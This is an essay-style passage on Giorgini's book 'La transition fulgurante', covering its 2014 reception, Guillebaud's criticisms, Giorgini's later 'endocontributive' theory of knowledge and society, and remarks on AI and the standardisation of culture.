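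Creative workers felt the effects early. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on the platform Upwork, and found that after the release of ChatGPT those in writing-related work got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. The losses also affected freelancers with strong records. They were small, but the model was far weaker than today's.

Hollywood's writers gained protection through collective bargaining. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which studios can't make writers use AI or count its output as a writer's work. The contract would have been unnecessary if machines had been unable to write scripts.

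Originality may still be worth paying for. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the assisted stories as better on average, but those stories were more alike, which fits Giorgini's later worry that AI standardises people. A writer with an unusual voice could benefit if stories become more alike, though the market has room for only a limited number of such writers.

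The other half of Giorgini's third stage, the ability to deal with people unlike oneself, has so far held up better. Health care supplied a large part of American job growth in 2024 and 2025, and nurses and care workers need this ability every day. Their jobs also require manual skill, which in Giorgini's history robots had already taken over. An ageing population would have raised demand for care anyway, so the growth doesn't prove that machines could never do the work.

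## Reception from 2014 and Giorgini's revision of the argument

Giorgini had asked people to contest his argument, and in November 2014 he debated an opponent at the Semaines sociales de France, whose annual session that year was about technoscience. Two Catholic laymen founded this forum to apply the Church's social teaching to current questions, and anyone can attend its annual session. Jean-Pierre Denis of the weekly *La Vie* chaired the debate and asked whether people had to choose between technology's prophets and its sceptics.

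Jean-Claude Guillebaud refused the label of sceptic. In Giorgini and Guillebaud, he said he only wanted to stay lucid and avoid "cyber-béatitude", a blissful faith in digital technology. He described a "fraternal disagreement" with Giorgini and thought him much keener on technology than Giorgini admitted. The two men were already connected, as Guillebaud sat on the forum's committee and Giorgini had helped to design the session, according to the proceedings from Semaines sociales de France.

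### Guillebaud's objections and Giorgini's replies

Guillebaud complained that the book describes one upheaval when at least five are happening at once. The West is losing the dominance it held for four centuries, and globalisation is taking part of the economy out of democratic control. Digital technology and genetics are each causing another upheaval. The fifth is ecological, because sustaining the present way of life would need five Earths.

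Giorgini replied that the book gave his partial view at one moment, and that he hoped readers would fill its gaps with their own thinking. That answer is inadequate for an essay about systemic change, though it would do for most others. If all the parts of a system act on one another, leaving out a large part can change the conclusions about the rest. Globalisation, for instance, also removed some of the factory jobs whose loss he attributed to machines.

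Guillebaud's count exaggerates the gap, since Giorgini's technoscience already includes digital technology and some genetics, such as a Brazilian plant that glows at night. The talk also covered ecology, but mainly as a field for inventions, such as micro-algae that would absorb carbon dioxide and produce fuel.

Guillebaud's objection about power was more damaging. He said that Giorgini starts from concrete situations but never mentions the power, domination and violence around them. He added that financial interests had taken control of science, and that large research programmes were now designed to produce a return on investment instead of knowledge. Giorgini answered that he agreed with almost everything Guillebaud had said, so either he had written very badly or his real thinking didn't come through in the book.

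Agreement doesn't make up for the analysis Giorgini left out. For example, he gave the rent and abilities of a Korean robot but didn't say who owned it or who got the savings. Whether such a machine makes a town richer or poorer depends on both.

Jérôme Vignon, the forum's president, came closer to an answer in his closing speech. He welcomed the new forms of cooperation but warned that they could turn into a kind of voluntary submission. He said the social ties that Pope John XXIII described in the 1961 encyclical *Mater et Magistra* had come with stronger public rules, whereas the new forms of cooperation helped people get round the rules. He therefore wanted tougher competition policy against dominant companies, with European and international rules.

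Guillebaud also thought that by advising people to "let go" (*lâcher prise*), the book accepted technology as a process that nobody steers. The advice reminded him of the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois, who, by Guillebaud's account, wanted people to give up thinking in the face of technological research. Technology would then become what Jacques Ellul, the French critic of technological society, called a "process without a subject".

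Giorgini said the advice to let go was meant for managers. He had seen the damage when companies prescribe every task and treat people as tools. Letting go meant changing the nature of control without allowing everything.

This clears up a misunderstanding but doesn't answer Guillebaud's question. A manager who stops checking every task still chooses the goals, sets the budget and can end the project. Nobody has these powers over technoscience as a whole, so advice that works in a company doesn't settle what a society should do. Guillebaud wanted society to decide which technologies it would have, though he didn't say through which institutions. Christophe Fourel, the economist who led the session's preparation, suggested part of an answer. He wanted citizen scientists, hackers and users who innovate to help make technical choices, which would apply Giorgini's networks to the problem Guillebaud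 had raised.

Guillebaud's most personal complaint concerned the *Convivialist Manifesto*, a text of June 2013 that he had helped to write. Giorgini calls it promising in his book, and Guillebaud wondered whether he had read it properly, since its positions are radically different from the book's. The sociologist Alain Caillé, who had brought together the group that wrote it, summarised it at the same session. Its 64 signatories hold that democracy can no longer depend on the hope of unlimited growth. They expect little further growth in rich countries and think the planet couldn't bear high growth everywhere. They want a new political ideology to replace liberalism, socialism, communism and anarchism.

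Giorgini, by contrast, had supported his case by citing a creative economy growing by 5 to 7% a year. Both sides still value cooperation outside the market, and Caillé called the internet a fantastic tool for bringing people together. Giorgini didn't reply to the complaint, though he could have said that he admired the manifesto's support for cooperation but rejected its economics.

Guillebaud's criticism was much stronger on transhumanism. He said that the book cites the 2002 American report on converging technologies without mentioning the frightening ideas that followed, such as the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence is supposed to escape human understanding. He also recounted that the roboticist Hans Moravec, when asked what he would do with everyone else if he could produce 100,000 augmented humans, replied that the dinosaurs had disappeared too.

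Guillebaud's history was partly inaccurate. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had made the singularity famous in 1993, nine years before the report. Peter Diamandis and Ray Kurzweil founded Singularity University, which Guillebaud attributed to Google, one of its backers. Guillebaud's worry about people who regard humanity as a failed experiment doesn't depend on these details.

Giorgini replied that he was calling for a "virulent" denunciation of what the transhumanists were preparing, and that he also wanted to examine it closely. In his talk, he had described mechanical arms and Google's plans without much criticism. But his later book *La tentation d'Eugénie* (2018) does critically examine plans to redesign human beings, including plans to adapt them to a badly damaged environment.

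### Reviews, prefaces and prizes

Independent reviews of *La transition fulgurante* are hard to find. Most of the response in print came from people who had worked with Giorgini or belonged to the same circles. Fourel called the book "very stimulating" at a session Giorgini hosted. ISTE Group (2022), by then his publisher, credited him with a "considerable" body of research in the introduction to a book on futures studies. Rifkin's praise came in a preface to one of Giorgini's books.

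The Catholic press was the natural place for reviews, but it had close ties to Giorgini. Bayard, which published the book, also owns the daily *La Croix*, and one of the paper's chief editors helped to design the 2014 session. The deputy editor of the Jesuit monthly *Études* spoke at the session. The proceedings reprint a selection of *La Croix* articles on technology and humanity, none of them about the book. Giorgini's author page at Cairn.info lists an article he wrote for the journal *Projet*.

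This doesn't make the praise insincere, but it does leave Guillebaud as the book's most searching critic. He argued about values and what the book left out, but didn't check whether its examples were true.

Vignon's preface is not an independent review either, since his forum had organised the 2014 session with Giorgini's university. In it, he called the upheaval an epistemological revolution, meaning a change in how people come to know things. This suggestion probably influenced Giorgini more than any review could have, and he returned to the idea seven years later.

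The book won the 2015 MERI ethics prize, according to Université Polytechnique Hauts-de-France. On 12 November 2018, Giorgini received a better-known award for *La tentation d'Eugénie*, a special prize from the political economy, statistics and finance section of the Académie des sciences morales et politiques, one of the five academies of the Institut de France. Université Catholique de Lille reported that he took it as recognition of his thinking and of the stimulating university around him. The prize shows that he had won respect outside his own circle by 2018, but it is not evidence for his 2014 forecasts.

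Giorgini wrote in 2021 that many ordinary readers had reproached him for his style, which he compared to that of a painter who adds layer after layer without a sketch. He said that he could only go round in circles, but that his thinking became more nuanced each time. It may have, but a claim is difficult to test if it changes slightly each time he returns to it.

### From symptoms to ways of knowing

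Giorgini promised a second volume in 2014, and *La fulgurante recréation* (Giorgini and Vaillant, 2016) continued the description of the upheaval. *Au crépuscule des lieux* ("At the twilight of places") then argued that the upheaval was breaking up places, including people's place in society and in their own minds. Giorgini thought the loss was also prompting people to create an antidote, "third places" where they could find meaning together. He returned to these as a source of hope in *La crise de la joie* (2020).

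Giorgini was still dissatisfied with his earlier work. In the foreword to *La révolution contributive* (ISTE, 2021), he wrote that it had concentrated on symptoms and hadn't gone deep enough into their sources in human knowledge. He now asked which changes in the production of knowledge, especially scientific knowledge, lay behind the transformation. He compared this to colouring a river at its source to see where its new course runs.

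Vignon's preface had pointed him in this direction, as had the philosopher Bertrand Vergely's preface to *Au crépuscule des lieux*. Vergely brought up Michel Foucault's idea of the *épistémè*, the framework of thought that people of one period share, mostly without noticing. Stanislas Deprez, who wrote philosophical commentaries for the 2021 book, gives the example of Renaissance thinkers, who reasoned from resemblance. It made sense to them to eat walnuts for a headache because a walnut looks like a brain. In Foucault's scheme, scholars of the next period classified things, and modern scholars explain them through their history.

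Giorgini believes another such framework is emerging. For three centuries, he argues, science took its model from Newton's physics, in which someone who knows the laws can predict and control the outcome. The new model would come from biology and quantum physics, where everything is connected and people can at best influence what happens.

The revised theory is more ambitious than the 2014 version but has less support. The internet, which Giorgini had credited with spreading meshed cooperation, runs on chips that engineers design and manufacture with very close control over every detail. A network of equals can therefore depend on the kind of science he thinks is giving way. He also relies heavily on the likeness between living systems and human networks, which is uncomfortably close to the reasoning about walnuts. Deprez notes that Foucault later limited the *épistémè* to the sciences because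 the idea had become too vague. Giorgini, with Deprez's approval, extends it again to all social organisation.

### Intelligence outside or inside the system

Giorgini introduces new terms for this theory. He calls a system "exodistributive" if an intelligent subject outside it models it and gives it orders, rules and tools to reach the desired goal. In an "endocontributive" system, the intelligence is spread among the parts, which together contribute to the purpose of the whole.

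A traffic junction is exodistributive when an operator in a control room watches the queues and changes the lights. A roundabout is largely endocontributive because drivers look at one another and decide when to go, but an engineer designed it and traffic law determines who gives way. Most real systems are mixtures of this kind, and the terms are more useful for comparing parts of a system than for classifying whole societies.

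Deprez applies the endocontributive and exodistributive models to whole societies. He draws on the anthropologist Pierre Clastres, who studied stateless peoples of the Americas. Their chiefs made peace within the group and had to be generous, but outside wartime they couldn't give orders, and nobody had to listen to them. Deprez finds this close to the endocontributive model, and sees states, with their rulers and ruled, as closer to the exodistributive one. He sees a modern parallel to the chiefs' societies in fab labs, workshops where people learn to make and repair things without depending on specialists.

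However, in Deprez's own summary, the whole group in Clastres's societies constrained each member, and the initiation rites amounted to torture. A system can therefore have no ruler and still leave the individual very little freedom. Guillebaud's objection about power applies here too, because Giorgini's terms cover power from above but not the power that members of a group have over one another.

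Giorgini's confidence in endocontributive systems comes mainly from biology. Living things have survived for almost four billion years although matter tends towards disorder, and he thinks societies can learn from how they did it. He borrows an explanation of growing complexity from the theorists of biology Francis Bailly, Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, which is that an organism needs a minimum of complexity to survive but has no upper limit.

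Suppose, for example, that many lineages start at the minimum, level 1. At each step a lineage is equally likely to move one level up or down, except that a lineage at level 1 stays there instead of moving down. The average level rises to 1.5 after one step and 1.75 after two, even though half of the lineages are then at level 1. This explains how complex animals can appear while bacteria stay simple and do very well.

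But the calculation involves no learning. The average rises by chance because there is a floor, whereas Giorgini wants to show that life has an inborn capacity to learn which is now at work in society. Life's survival over four billion years doesn't show this either, since the biosphere lasted while countless species died out. Giorgini accepts this, and even writes that global warming could end the human species while the rest of life continues. He reasonably calls his own hope a wager.

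Giorgini's turn to biology did bring him closer to Guillebaud on ecology, which is now central to his argument. The 2021 book rejects technical fixes such as scattering diamond dust in the atmosphere to cool the planet. It also cites Ellul, whom Guillebaud had used against Giorgini, for the view that technology can't solve more problems than it creates. By 2024 Giorgini was directing his university's project on "integral ecology".

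Even so, he underrates control from above when he asks people to replace the "arrogance" of mastery with the humility of influence. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They imposed limits on manufacturers, and the layer is now recovering. It is hard to see how scattered local initiatives could have achieved this.

### Diversity and artificial intelligence

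Giorgini made his frankest revision in 2021, when he admitted that technology had not broken up mass society. The American futurologists Alvin and Heidi Toffler had dreamed that it would, and internet enthusiasts later took up the idea. In this vision, people would mix cultures freely and become more aware of what they had in common. Giorgini still saw "undeniable" progress towards it.

He blamed the uniformity that technical systems require. He wrote that AI continues to standardise people and steer them towards the most probable situations, including in what they buy. An online shop can do this unintentionally by recommending what similar customers have bought, since some people follow the recommendations and their purchases become the data for the next ones. Giorgini gave no measurements, but the later experiment in which AI-assisted stories became more alike offers some support.

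The admission also affects Giorgini's 2014 claim that technology and new habits of cooperation strengthen each other. The online shop has the same kind of feedback loop, but it produces uniformity. Such a loop can therefore speed up a change without moving it in the direction he hoped for. Giorgini doesn't draw this conclusion, and he still believes that a contributory revolution is under way.

His worry about uniformity is reasonable, but he misnames the standardising effect "entropisation". He seems to be thinking of something like milk spreading through coffee until no differences remain, but he also defines entropy as unpredictability, which standardisation lowers. In information theory, the entropy of a set of choices is *H* = −Σ*p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of people who make choice *i*. *H* is 2 bits if four books are equally popular and 0 if everyone reads the same book.

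Giorgini has kept working on AI. In 2022 he and Thierry Magnin, who had also taken part in the 2014 session, published *Vers une civilisation de l'algorithme* ("Towards a civilisation of the algorithm"), a Christian view of the ethical challenge. In February 2024 he gave a public lecture on AI in Valenciennes. Université Polytechnique Hauts-de-France advertised it as "Between hopes and concerns" and promised an analysis of legitimate fears about jobs, privacy, security and ethics. That description is the organisers', and Giorgini's own statements about the chatbots that have spread since late 2022 are hard to find.

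Chatbots would be a good test of Giorgini's terms. In an endocontributive system, the parts contribute to a purpose of the whole. Chatbots look endocontributive because their models learned from text written by millions of people. But those people supplied only the material. Most of them never knew they were contributing, and a company outside the group decided what each model was for and how it should behave.
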